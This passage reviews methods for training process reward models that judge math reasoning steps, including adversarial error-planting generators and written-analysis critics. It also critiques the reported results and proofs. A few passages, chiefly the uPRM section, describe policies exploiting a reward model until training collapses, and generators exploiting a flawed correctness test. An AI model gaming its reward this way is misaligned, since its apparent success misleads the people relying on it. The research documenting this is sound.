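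The gains were still large. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after filtering and 57.4 after the second stage. The accuracies reported with the 44.3 imply a score of about 47, so filtering probably accounts for more than half of the gain. The final PRM found the first error in 65.5% of flawed GSM8K solutions and 32.9% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, roughly 2 to 2.5 times as many as without any correction. It also accepted 61.9% of sound Omni-MATH solutions, up from 54.6%, so it hadn't simply become stricter, as PRISM had on the same problems.

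It still scored well below the Qwen PRM, which reached 73.5 in the same comparison after training on more than ten times as many samples. In Best-of-8, label correction raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, but a majority vote without a PRM reached 75.8%.

### Learning from the weakest step

A June 2026 method by Jia and colleagues uses no step labels, only whether each final answer is right. It assumes that a solution is flawed if any of its steps is. If $e_t$ is the predicted probability that the first $t$ steps contain an error, an obvious objective would train the largest $e_t$ to match the label of the whole solution.

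When the team tried this, the PRM turned into an ORM. It gave a meaningful output only after the last step and a trivial value everywhere else, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the label. They therefore replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which likelier errors weigh more:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_{t=1}^{K} w_t e_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(e_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(e_j/\tau)}.$$

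The loss is the cross-entropy between $\hat{e}$ and the solution's label, which here is 1 if the final answer is wrong. The temperature $\tau$ controls the weights. A very small $\tau$ gives the maximum, and a very large $\tau$ gives the plain average.

For the four lines on the school equation, a good PRM might give error probabilities of 0.02, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96. With $\tau = 1$, these combine to about 0.84. A PRM that detects the error only in the last line, with 0, 0, 0 and 0.96, gets 0.45 and a higher loss, so training rewards flagging the error early. The first PRM could lower its loss on this solution further by also flagging the factoring, but the same factoring appears in solutions with the right answer, where flagging it increases the loss.

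Jia and colleagues prove that the true labels minimise the expected loss if $\tau$ is small enough and sound prefixes aren't too over-represented in wrong solutions. But their main experiments use $\tau = 1$, which did best of the 20 values tried on the MATH part of ProcessBench. At that temperature, no prefix can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the objective is quite far from a true "weakest link" and the proof may not apply.

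The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. The same base model trained on the same solutions with Monte Carlo labels averaged 27.8, so ignoring those labels worked better than using them in the standard way. On the hard Omni-MATH problems, however, the new PRM scored 19.9, below PQM's 24.5. PQM uses estimated first-error positions to rank steps.

Right answers with wrong reasoning break the method's assumption, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If the question asks for the smallest solution, the answer 2 is correct and the loss trains the PRM to treat the division as sound. In one of their smaller experiments, they derived whole-solution labels from PRM800K's human step labels, so that a solution with a flawed step counted as wrong even if its answer was right. With a lower temperature of 0.2, the method then nearly matched a PRM trained on the locations of the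 errors. Reliable labels for whether a solution contains an error may therefore be almost as useful as labels for where it is, at least for a 4-billion-parameter model on these problems. However, final answers don't provide such reliable labels.

### Learning without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues went further in May 2026 and trained a PRM, called uPRM, without step labels or known answers. The training signal comes from a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The team inserts a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, and reads off the probabilities that the language model assigns to these signs. The score of a proposed position $j$ is

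$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

The score for the proposal that there is no error is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. Suppose the model gives the factoring a 95% chance of a plus and the division a 40% chance of a minus. Naming the division as the error then scores $\log(0.95 \times 0.40) = -0.97$. If the last two lines each get a 90% chance of a plus, "no error" scores $\log(0.95 \times 0.60 \times 0.90 \times 0.90) = -0.77$, which is higher, so "no error" is selected. The score measures how plausible the steps are under the language model, so the PRM will tend to miss flaws that are plausible under that model.

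To get better judgements, Gadetsky and colleagues put about 13 solutions into one prompt, so that the proposed labels for earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The PRM, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, proposes the error positions, and reinforcement learning favours proposals with a high joint score. Labelling every solution the same way can also score highly, so the team added a penalty that starts when more than roughly three quarters of the proposals are "error in the first step" or "no error".

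The uPRM scored 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The original language model, judging one solution at a time, scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6. Training therefore extracted knowledge the model had but did not use reliably. The scores are still low. On Omni-MATH, the uPRM found the first error in 34% of flawed solutions and accepted only 48% of sound ones. It also benefited indirectly from human work, since its training solutions come from PRM800K, whose collectors used PRMs trained on human labels to pick out convincing errors.

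uPRM was a more stable training reward than a counterpart trained on PRM800K's human labels. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the counterpart's scores collapsed within 50 iterations, while training on uPRM's scores finished without any sign of collapse. With the more general Qwen2.5-7B, both runs collapsed, the counterpart's after about 30 iterations and uPRM's after about 100. In uPRM's case, the policy wrote one sensible step and stopped. These runs are evidence of how easily a policy can exploit each PRM, but they don't show that uPRM is better at recognising subtle errors.

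### Breaks, repairs and the value of step labels

Gan and colleagues use some step labels, but far fewer than usual. Their method from September 2026, Reasoning State Propagation, combines 20% of PRM800K with solutions labelled only as right or wrong. For each step, the PRM predicts a break probability $b_t$, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\rho_t$, that it resolves an earlier error. The probability $g_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

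$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\rho_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

Suppose $g$ is 0.98 after the factoring, and the division has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0. Then $g$ falls to about 0.10. The next line covers the possibility that $x-3$ is zero and adds the solution $x=3$. If that line has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, $g$ recovers to about 0.91. A PRM that follows the usual rule that everything after the first error is wrong would have to keep the score low.

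The loss is the sum of two cross-entropies, one comparing $g_t$ with the label at every annotated step and one comparing the final $g_K$ with the label of the whole solution. Because $g_K$ depends on every earlier break and repair probability, the second term also trains the PRM on intermediate steps. Its reach depends on $1-b_t-\rho_t$, the change in $g_t$ per unit change in $g_{t-1}$. The median of this quantity in the trained model is only 0.09. At that value, less than 1% of the signal gets through two steps, and each score is close to a fresh judgement of the prefix. Propagation still helped during training, since blocking the final label from influencing earlier steps lowered the ProcessBench average from 65.8 to 61.8.

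A PRM with the same base model and step labels, but no whole-solution labels, averaged 56.6. Adding whole-solution labels through a loss on the last step's score raised the average to 61.5, and the new structure raised it to 65.8, so each accounted for roughly half of the improvement. Increasing the number of whole-solution labels from one to nine for each step-labelled solution improved beam search and reinforcement learning but left error-finding scores on ProcessBench roughly stable. These labels were cleaner than plain answer checks because a 72-billion-parameter reward model had helped to filter them.

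Filling in the missing step labels with the PRM's own confident predictions worked very badly, and that version averaged 2.1. Xie and colleagues had made self-correction work, but they started with a label for every step and replaced it only where the PRM's prediction differed.

The table brings together the average ProcessBench scores. The base models differ, so small gaps in it mean little.

| PRM | Size | Labels | Average |
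|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 7B | Final answers | 40.2 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | 14B | None | 48.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7B | Corrected Monte Carlo labels | 57.4 |
| Gan and colleagues | 4B | 20% of PRM800K, filtered whole-solution labels | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7B | Large-scale step labels | 70.5–73.5 |

The Qwen PRM, with its large-scale step annotation, still led overall. Gan and colleagues gave it 70.5 overall but report that their own PRM beat it on the MATH part, 71.5 to 67.3. That result is doubtful, because both Xie and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues give the Qwen PRM about 77 on the same problems. Zhang and colleagues produced the Qwen PRM's step labels automatically and filtered them by checking whether different labelling methods agreed, so its lead is not evidence that people have to do the labelling.

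## Does training against a model that plants errors help?

Even with better losses and cleaner labels, a PRM still depends on which errors its training data contain. Some teams have therefore added a generator, a second model that creates new errors by rewriting correct steps so that they are wrong but still look right. The discriminator judges each rewritten step and earns a reward if it catches the error; otherwise the generator earns one. In principle, the errors get subtler as the discriminator improves, and nobody has to label them by hand.

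### One step through a full round

In a method called Self-Play Critic, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, pair a generator with a critic that writes a short analysis before its verdict. Suppose that a third model, the solver, has factored the school equation and then moved everything to one side, giving $(x-3)(x-2)=0$. A round then runs as follows:

1. The generator reads the problem, the factoring and the correct next step. It picks one of five kinds of error, here a calculation error, and rewrites the step as "divide both sides by $x-3$, so $x=2$".
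2. The solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. Say that it finds both solutions every time from the original and stops at $x=2$ every time from the rewrite. Its success rate falls from 100% to 0%, so the rewrite counts as a real error.
3. The critic reads the problem, the factoring and the division, and writes its analysis and verdict.
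4. If the verdict is "correct", the generator receives +1 and the critic −1. If it is "incorrect", the rewards are the other way round.

Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. If the critic approved the division, the generator will cancel factors more often and the critic will be less likely to repeat the analysis that led to the approval. The critic also has to judge correct steps, because otherwise it could win every round by rejecting every step.

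### Which planted errors count as real

Chen and colleagues accept a planted error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. This Monte Carlo test is safer than the usual hard label. If the solver recovers from a wrong step by luck, the test leaves that step out of the critic's training data, whereas the hard label would mark it "correct".

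However, the test limits the errors in the critic's training data to those that the solver never repairs and that always change the final answer. If the question asks only for the smallest solution, dividing by $x-3$ still leads to 2, so the success rate doesn't fall and the generator learns to avoid that rewrite. The critic's correct steps come from solutions with the right final answer, so the same division could also enter the data labelled "correct". Success rates also depend on which model continues the solution, as Xie and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues use three solvers, which adds variety but doesn't remove that dependence.

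The method also relies on more human labelling than its abstract suggests. The generator and critic both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and are then fine-tuned with supervision on material from PRM800K. The generator learns from 13,000 examples in which GPT-4 explains how to turn a correct step into a wrong one. The critic learns from 21,800 critiques that a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote and a GPT-4 model shortened. The team kept only critiques whose verdict matched the human label. Human step labels were therefore still needed for this initial training, though not for the later rounds.

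### Keeping the game balanced

The generator was weaker than the critic from the start, and the gap widened. After one round of training for both, the generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained the critic on those games, its accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, possibly because of overfitting. They then paired the trained generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They trained the original critic on these games and those from the first round to produce the final critic, which reached 77.7% on ProcessBench.

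The generator also needs the solver's feedback. Without harmless rewrites as negative examples in training, only 12.1% of the generator's rewrites broke the solver's solution, compared with 33.6% for the final generator. But the final generator's errors were no harder to detect than those of the previous round. It fooled the original critic 30.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for its predecessor. The supposed progression towards subtler errors seems to have stalled after one round, at least for a generator of this size.

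### Self-Play Critic on natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on errors that models had made on their own, though the task was easier than identifying the first error. They cut each ProcessBench solution off at one step and asked the critic whether that step was correct, using 1,700 correct and 1,700 wrong steps, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose from 70.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 77.7% after two rounds of self-play, with gains of six to nine points on each of the benchmark's four parts. Most of the overall gain came from the first round. The second added only 0.9 points, not much more than the sampling error. The distilled R1 model that had written the original critiques scored 75.2%.

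On test steps from PRM800K, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. The table shows this result and the one for DeltaBench's long chains of thought, separately for correct and wrong steps (in percent).

| Critic | PRM800K: correct accepted | PRM800K: wrong rejected | DeltaBench: correct accepted | DeltaBench: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 67.8 | 74.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| Round 1 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
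| Round 2 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 52.8 |

Most of the improvement is in accepting correct steps. On PRM800K, the final critic catches only 2.7 percentage points more errors than the initial one. On DeltaBench, it catches 11 points fewer, but the average still rises from 54.9% to 60.5% because the critic raises far fewer false alarms. The initial critic rejected more than half of the correct steps in DeltaBench, so the final critic is more usable, but this is an odd result for a method designed to catch more errors.

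Chen and colleagues also had the critic check each step as a solver wrote it, with up to five retries for a rejected step. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500 from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five answers reached 82.0% without the critic. Combining the critic with the vote gave 85.2%, compared with 84.6% for the vote combined with a PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K.

### Adversarially Trained PRMs

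Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply the idea to a PRM that gives a verdict without an analysis. The paper later appeared at the ICML 2026 conference. Both players are copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and the generator rewrites steps from the reference solutions in MATH's training set. The payoffs are:

| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator | PRM |
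|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator receives a larger penalty for writing a harmless step than for planting an error that the PRM catches, so training still pushes it to plant real errors even when the PRM catches all of them. Self-Play Critic penalises both outcomes equally.

Training alternates between the two models, with five updates to one while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's training examples are reference steps. The other half are errors planted by the current generator and by earlier versions of it, which are included so that the PRM can still catch simpler errors.

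Juneja and colleagues illustrate the generator's progress with a problem about a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounts the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly finds a probability of 2/6 in the odd case and 1/6 in the even case, but weights the two cases equally and gets 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because the even case is twice as likely. The flaw is subtle because only the weighting is wrong.

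### An automatic test of wrongness

Juneja and colleagues use a program to decide whether the generator's step is wrong by comparing it with the reference step. The generator's step must first be close to the reference: between half and twice as long, similar in meaning according to an embedding model, and with a normalised edit distance of at most 0.35. The program then checks for formulas or values that differ from the reference, division by zero, unmet conditions of a theorem, inconsistent units and changes in what a symbol stands for.

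A step can differ from the reference without being wrong. If the reference solution factors a quadratic and the rewrite applies the quadratic formula, both are sound. Labelling the rewrite "wrong" would train the PRM to reject valid alternatives.

The team also can't have run quite what the paper describes. As printed, the rule appears to count a step as wrong only if *every* check finds a fault. A plain algebra step involves neither units nor a named theorem, so almost nothing would qualify. The die example doesn't fit the description either, because its late error should fail the limit on edit distance. The difference in length between that error and the shorter reference step is alone about 44% of the longer text. Juneja and colleagues report no comparison of the program's labels with human ones, so we can't easily tell how many are wrong.

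### The reported gain of 3.4 points

The main experiment measures how much a PRM helps a solver that can sample each step up to five times. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain across four solvers and five benchmarks of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on tree-search data. In the November 2025 version of the paper, some of the printed averages don't match the columns beside them. The table compares the printed averages with the simple means of the five benchmark scores.

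| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed | ReST-MCTS, simple mean | Adversarial PRM, printed | Adversarial PRM, simple mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 |

Weighting the benchmarks by size might explain some of the mismatches, but not the one for Gemma-3-27B. The printed averages for that solver differ by 12.6 points, while the largest difference on any single benchmark is 6.4, so no set of weights applied to both rows can produce the printed averages. If each average is a simple mean of the benchmark scores, the average gain over the four solvers is 2.3 points.

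The error also affects one of the paper's arguments. Juneja and colleagues write that PRMs trained on fixed data become less useful as solvers grow. They cite a result with Gemma-3-27B, where ReST-MCTS falls 7.6 points behind a prompting method. That gap depends on the 72.6, and with simple means ReST-MCTS is about 2 points ahead. The version presented at ICML may have corrected these numbers.

Where the gains occur is more encouraging than their size. The adversarial PRM did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS on MATH-500, which resembles its training data, but gained 3.1 points on JEEBench, drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. (The paper attributes a 5.3-point gain to JEEBench, which looks like a mix-up between the two benchmarks.) The ICML summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* likewise states that the method helps most on unfamiliar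 kinds of problem. On science questions, the adversarial PRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points, though with the smallest solver the prompting method beat both PRMs by more than 4 points.

Two other results are relevant to whether the adversary helps. One baseline, listed as "Hard Neg.", is presumably a PRM trained on a fixed set of hard negatives. The adversarial PRM's simple mean was about 3 points higher than this baseline's with GPT-OSS-120B and almost 6 points higher with Gemma-3-27B. When Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B by reinforcement learning, it reached 86.8% on MATH-500 with the adversarial PRM's scores, 83.0% with ReST-MCTS's and 80.0% with a reward for final answers alone. The PRM runs also included a final-answer reward, which probably helped prevent the collapses seen when a PRM's score is the only reward.

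### What the convergence theorem covers

Juneja and colleagues also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and that training converges to it quickly. The first proof assumes that a policy can be any probability distribution over possible outputs. A neural network with 8 billion weights can't represent every such distribution, and training may not find the best one it can represent. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't claim to have found the equilibrium.

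The convergence proof has a further gap. The training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model and a bonus for varied outputs, which make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own strategy. The paper infers that the two players' joint dynamics are therefore stable. This works in a zero-sum game of this form, but not in general. Suppose that two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and receive

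$$U_1 = xy - \tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2, \qquad U_2 = xy - \tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2.$$

Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number, and $x=y=0$ is an equilibrium. If each player follows the slope of its payoff, $x$ changes at the rate $y-\tau x$ and $y$ at the rate $x-\tau y$. If $\tau$ is below 1 and the two numbers are equal and slightly above zero, both grow at the rate $1-\tau$, moving away from the equilibrium. If the second payoff contained $-xy$ instead of $xy$, the interaction terms would cancel and the players would settle at zero.

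Juneja and colleagues stress that their game is not zero-sum. They also set both stabilising coefficients to 0.01, while the payoffs are as large as 1. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about the actual training run. The stabilisers may still help in practice. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, removing the special optimiser lowered accuracy on MATH from 91.0% to 84.6%, and removing the bonus for variety lowered it to 86.4%.

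### Errors that the generator doesn't plant

One of the paper's examples closely resembles the school equation. A solver asked to evaluate $(x^5-1)/(x-1)$ at $x=1$ cancels $x-1$, substitutes 1 and gets 5. The cancellation isn't valid at $x=1$, where the expression is undefined and 5 is only its limit. The adversarial PRM flagged the step, while ReST-MCTS accepted it.

The PRM was worse at noticing when a proof applied a theorem whose conditions didn't hold. In one case, a solver had to show that $f(a)+f(b)+f(c)$ is at most 3/2, where $f(x) = x/(1+x^2)$ and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive numbers that add up to 3. It used Jensen's inequality, which requires $f$ to be concave, but $f$ is concave only up to $\sqrt{3}$ and one of the numbers may be larger. The PRM accepted the proof. The inequality is true, since each term is at most 1/2, so checking the conclusion would not have exposed the flaw.

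In another case, a solver applied the alternating series test to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt{n}\rfloor}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

whose signs change in ever longer blocks instead of term by term. The PRM missed this too. The paper's own comment on the example says that the series converges conditionally, but it diverges, because each block adds up to roughly 2 in absolute value and the partial sums keep swinging back and forth. Subtle errors of this kind are evidently hard to label correctly even for people who are looking for them.

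Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator is poor at planting errors that target a theorem's conditions, perhaps because the underlying model is too small. If so, the approach has a general limit, because the PRM is trained only on the kinds of error that the generator can write. They also found that a larger generator improved results more than a larger PRM did. This fits their explanation, although the larger model in that test was also from an older generation.

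### A discriminator trained alongside the solver

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, avoid planted errors altogether. Their discriminator judges the solver's own reasoning, and the two models train together. (*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) does use corrupted reasoning, but to teach the solver itself to recover from errors.) The method, published at ICLR 2026, cuts each chain of reasoning into slices of about 320 tokens. The discriminator marks every slice as sound or unsound, and the share of sound slices is the score $R^s$. With $R^m = 1$ for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the solver's reward is

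$$R_{\text{solver}} = R^m + R^s.$$

A correct solution with nine of ten slices approved scores 1.9. A wrong solution with all its slices approved scores 1.0, the same as a correct solution with none approved.

The discriminator's own reward is $R^d + 0.5\,R^a$. The first term is the standard objective of a generative adversarial network, a method originally developed for generating images:

$$R^d = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log M(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[\log(1-M(x))].$$

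$M(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate that slice $x$ comes from a reference solution rather than the solver. The second term, $R^a$, measures how often the verdicts on slices agree with whether the final answer was right.

Neither term measures whether a slice is valid. The first rewards the discriminator for recognising the source of a text, which may depend on style. Liu and colleagues use this to train a solver to imitate Gemini's way of reasoning, after which experts could tell the two models' texts apart only 55.9% of the time, down from 82.3%. The second term labels every slice by whether the final answer is correct. If a solution to the school equation ends with only $x=2$, the discriminator is rewarded for rejecting the factoring, even though that step is sound. The discriminator learns from validity labels only in a preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning, which uses judgments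 by OpenAI's o4-mini on slices of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The solvers did improve. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 54.0% to 61.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama version went from 43.7% to 53.7%. On the easier MATH-500, the gains were 0.5 points for Qwen and 3.2 for Llama. The Qwen solver reached 56.3% on the AIME with ordinary reinforcement learning and 58.6% with a fixed discriminator, so training the discriminator jointly with the solver added 2.7 points. That is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, though the scores are averaged over 30 runs.

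These are results for the solver. Liu and colleagues do not report how accurately the discriminator finds labelled errors, and their sample verdicts are mixed. In one, it correctly notices that a solver has overlooked an exceptional case. In another, it approves a solver's claim that the minimum of an expression is 15, and identifies the expression as

$$\sqrt{x^2+144}+\sqrt{(15-x)^2+81}.$$

The first root is at least 12 and the second at least 9, so their sum is at least 21. The discriminator calls the reasoning "rigorous and accurate", but it either misquoted the problem or approved a wrong answer.

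### Do planted errors prepare a discriminator for natural ones?

The main objection to this approach is that a generator's errors may differ from those that solvers make unprompted. A discriminator could then learn to spot signs of rewriting, as it could with the planted errors in benchmarks. A faulty test of wrongness would make this worse, because the generator is rewarded for exploiting it. If the test labels some sound steps as wrong, the generator earns especially high rewards for producing them, since a good PRM will accept them.

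Two results are evidence against the strong form of this objection, that the discriminators learn only to detect signs of rewriting. Self-Play Critic trained its critic on planted errors, and the critic improved at detecting natural ones in all four parts of ProcessBench, which include solutions by models that took no part in the training. Juneja and colleagues report that their PRM agreed with the human labels on a subset of PRM800K better than the baselines did.

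A critic trained on planted errors seems to catch natural errors better when they resemble the planted ones. After one round of training for both models, Chen and colleagues' critic caught 86.8% of the errors that the generator planted. It caught 86.1% of the natural errors in the PRM800K test set, which comes from the same source as the generator's initial examples, but only 49.3% of those in DeltaBench's long drafts. These drafts differ from the training data in length and style as well as in their errors, and any of these differences may have contributed to the drop.

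It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from planting errors. Self-Play Critic adds both new errors and reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning might help on its own. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a critic trained with the same reinforcement learning on PRM800K's human-labelled errors, which would separate the two effects. Juneja and colleagues' comparison with "Hard Neg." comes closer to isolating the effect of planted errors, but it measures the solver's accuracy, which can rise without the PRM getting better at finding subtle errors.

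## Does writing out the check help, and is imitation enough to teach it?

A critic that outperforms a PRM usually differs from it in three ways. It writes an analysis instead of only giving a score, it may have been trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, and its training data may be better. Many papers change more than one of these at once. For example, after initial supervised training, Self-Play Critic added reinforcement learning and new errors at the same time.

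Imitation here means supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example checks, so the loss has one term for every token. If the analysis has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, 300 of the 301 terms train the critic to reproduce the example's wording. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own analysis and is trained to make its verdict match the step's label, so the wording matters only if it changes the verdict.

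### Checks copied from another model

According to *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), researchers first tried written checks on whole solutions, in work such as *Generative Verifiers* (2024). ThinkPRM and GenPRM applied the idea to single steps in 2025. Both learn by rejection sampling, in which a model writes many checks and the developers fine-tune on the ones that pass a filter.

To build ThinkPRM, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025) prompted the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview to check PRM800K solutions step by step. They kept a written check only if it gave a readable verdict on every step, all its verdicts matched the human labels, and it stayed under a length limit. They stopped at 1,000 checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on them.

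The filter needs step labels but no human-written critiques, which reduces annotation work. It probably also removes many examples of the subtlest errors. Suppose QwQ judges the factoring of the school equation correctly 95% of the time but catches the division by $x-3$ only 20% of the time. Then 19% of its checks of those two lines pass the filter, compared with 90% for two lines as easy as the factoring. The surviving checks over-represent errors that QwQ already finds. A check that marks the division wrong for a bad reason also passes, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious checks may remain.

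For comparison, the team trained a score-only PRM from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench with about 1% as many labels. When the two models guided the choice of answers outside mathematics, ThinkPRM led by 8 points on graduate-level science questions and 4.5 points on programming problems.

This comparison uses the same base model but different training data. A step label is a single bit, whereas a ThinkPRM example can contain thousands of tokens of QwQ's reasoning. The smaller versions may therefore have gained from copying a larger model rather than from writing out the check.

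Fine-tuning partly taught the models to finish their critiques. Without it, the same models, when prompted as critics, often looped, ran out of tokens or tried to solve the problem themselves. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the smallest model's score by more than 70 points, which is too much to attribute to better mathematics.

GenPRM's results are less encouraging, since its balanced accuracy on PRMBench was almost the same as that of the score-only Qwen PRM. But the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of writing out the check.

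### The same model with and without an analysis

StepWiser comes closest to separating the form of the output from the training signal. Xiong and colleagues split a policy's solutions into coherent chunks and sampled 16 continuations from each. In their main ablation, a chunk counts as correct if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the model. Suppose 12 of 16 continuations solve the school equation after the factoring, but only 2 of 16 after the division. The usual hard Monte Carlo rule would label the division "correct" because some continuations succeed. The ratio rule labels it "wrong" because the success rate after the division is only about 0.17 times the rate before it.

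The team then trained discriminators from the same Qwen2.5 base models on these labels. Under reinforcement learning, a discriminator received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. The table shows average ProcessBench scores.

| Output | Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Imitation | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Written analysis | Imitation | 23.1 | not reported |
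| Bare verdict | Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written analysis | Reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

The analysis added 12.6 points at 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, but only 1.9 at 1.5 billion. It added nothing to the smaller model when trained by imitation. An appendix lists 38.7 instead of 35.7 for what seems to be the same 7B model, so differences of two or three points mean little. The 12.6-point gain is more convincing because both models went through the same reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model has more reasoning ability for the analysis to draw on.

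Nearly all of that gain is in finding errors. On average across the four parts of ProcessBench, the 7B critic found the first error in 59% of flawed solutions with the analysis and 40% without it. It accepted 63% of sound solutions with the analysis and 62% without it. The paper describes a general decline in both abilities when the analysis is removed, but its figures show a decline mainly in finding errors.

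One of the paper's examples shows how writing out the check can help. In a game, Alice has to keep at least one pebble in each of 60 boxes, and a solver claims that the totals in two groups of boxes must therefore differ by at most 1. The critic restates the condition, compares the claim with it and concludes that the claim doesn't follow.

In another, less reassuring example, a problem includes Cindy's "math and science books", which weigh 2 pounds each, and the solver misreads this as two books of each kind. The critic correctly approves a later line about an English book, but its analysis repeats the misreading as if the problem had stated it. A reward based only on the verdict can't correct this error in the analysis. The critic's prompt also covers only "explicit errors", so it is unclear whether the gain extends to missing conditions such as $x \neq 3$.

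A model's knowledge can also be used without having the model write anything. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models could tell if an answer to a science question met a written criterion. They compared a model's generated yes-or-no verdicts with those of a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") was 0.835 for the probe and 0.443 for the generated verdicts.

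Much of that gap arises because the probe was trained for the task and the model wasn't. Fine-tuning the model raised the score of its generated verdicts to 0.708, still below the probe's. On a second dataset, the fine-tuned model's verdicts were more accurate than the probe's (0.902 to 0.875). The experiment doesn't contradict StepWiser, because the model gave its verdicts without an analysis and the labels came from GPT-4o. It does show that a model's activations can contain information that is missing from its generated verdict.

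### What reinforcement learning adds

In the StepWiser table, replacing imitation with reinforcement learning raised the scores of the models that give only a verdict by 10.2 and 12.2 points, and the score of the small model that also writes an analysis by 13.1 points. The base model and labels stayed the same, but the imitation-trained model read a solution as a conversation with one step per turn, while reinforcement learning used a separate prompt for each chunk. The paper also describes balancing correct and wrong chunks only for reinforcement learning, so part of the gain may come from the data.

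Training a critic to imitate written analyses failed in StepWiser but worked in ThinkPRM, even at 1.5 billion parameters. ThinkPRM started from models that already reasoned at length and trained them to copy a much larger one. StepWiser started from ordinary instruction-tuned models, and its rejection-sampled analyses were probably the small model's own. Imitation may have failed there because those analyses were poor. Training a 7B or larger critic both ways on good analyses would be a better test, but StepWiser doesn't include one.

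Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train what they call an Explanatory Verifier from Qwen3-8B. It reads two solutions to the same problem, writes an analysis and rates each solution from 0 to 10. A rating $v$ becomes a probability $\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08v$, and the reward for each solution is

$$y\log\hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is the PRM's cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so the difference from SFT lies in who writes the text rather than in how the verdict is scored. The expected reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability. A critic that is 70% sure should therefore give 7.5, and a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.

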